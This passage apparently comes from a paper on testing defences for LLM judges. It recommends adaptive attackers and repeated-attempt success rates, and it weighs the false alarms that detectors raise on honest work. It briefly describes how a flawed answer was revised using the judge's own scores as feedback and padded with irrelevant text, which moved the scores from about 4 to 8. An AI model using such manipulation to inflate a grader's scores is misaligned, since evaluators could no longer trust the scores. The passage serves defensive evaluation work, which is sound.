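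The next test should use an attacker who knows the defence and can adapt to it. Li and colleagues did not include such an attacker in their comparison of eight defences, but their attack on Alibaba's commercial judge shows why it matters. Several standard attacks barely changed the judge's scores. Li and colleagues then revised a flawed answer using those scores as feedback and added irrelevant text at the end. As the length of that text changed, the overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10, although the flawed part of the answer stayed the same. This single example shows that the weakness exists, but not how common it is.

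The tester should give this attacker as much access as a real one could get. If the judge's parameters can be downloaded, the tester should include searches like ASTRA. If the judge is behind a public interface, the tester can train an attack model on the judge's replies. If the organiser uses a panel, the attack should target the combined verdict, because testing with an attack tuned to one member may underestimate the risk to the whole panel.

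Results should also include success rates measured directly over repeated attempts. An attack that works only 2% of the time would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some targets resist every version of an attack, so this calculation can overstate the risk. One earlier method that Yin and colleagues tested succeeded 48% of the time on a single attempt and 70% of the time within ten, while independent attempts would give more than 99%.

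Finally, the tester should run the complete defence on honest work. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submissions contain an attack. A filter that rejects a third of honest work, as the LLM detector did in Li and colleagues' tests, would reject 3,300 honest submissions. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would reject 99, about as many as there are attacks. False-alarm rates can also differ unfairly between groups, which an average doesn't show. The LLM detector accepted two thirds of harmless translations overall, but the standard deviation across the six language directions was 30 percentage points, so candidates working in some languages would have far more honest work rejected than others.
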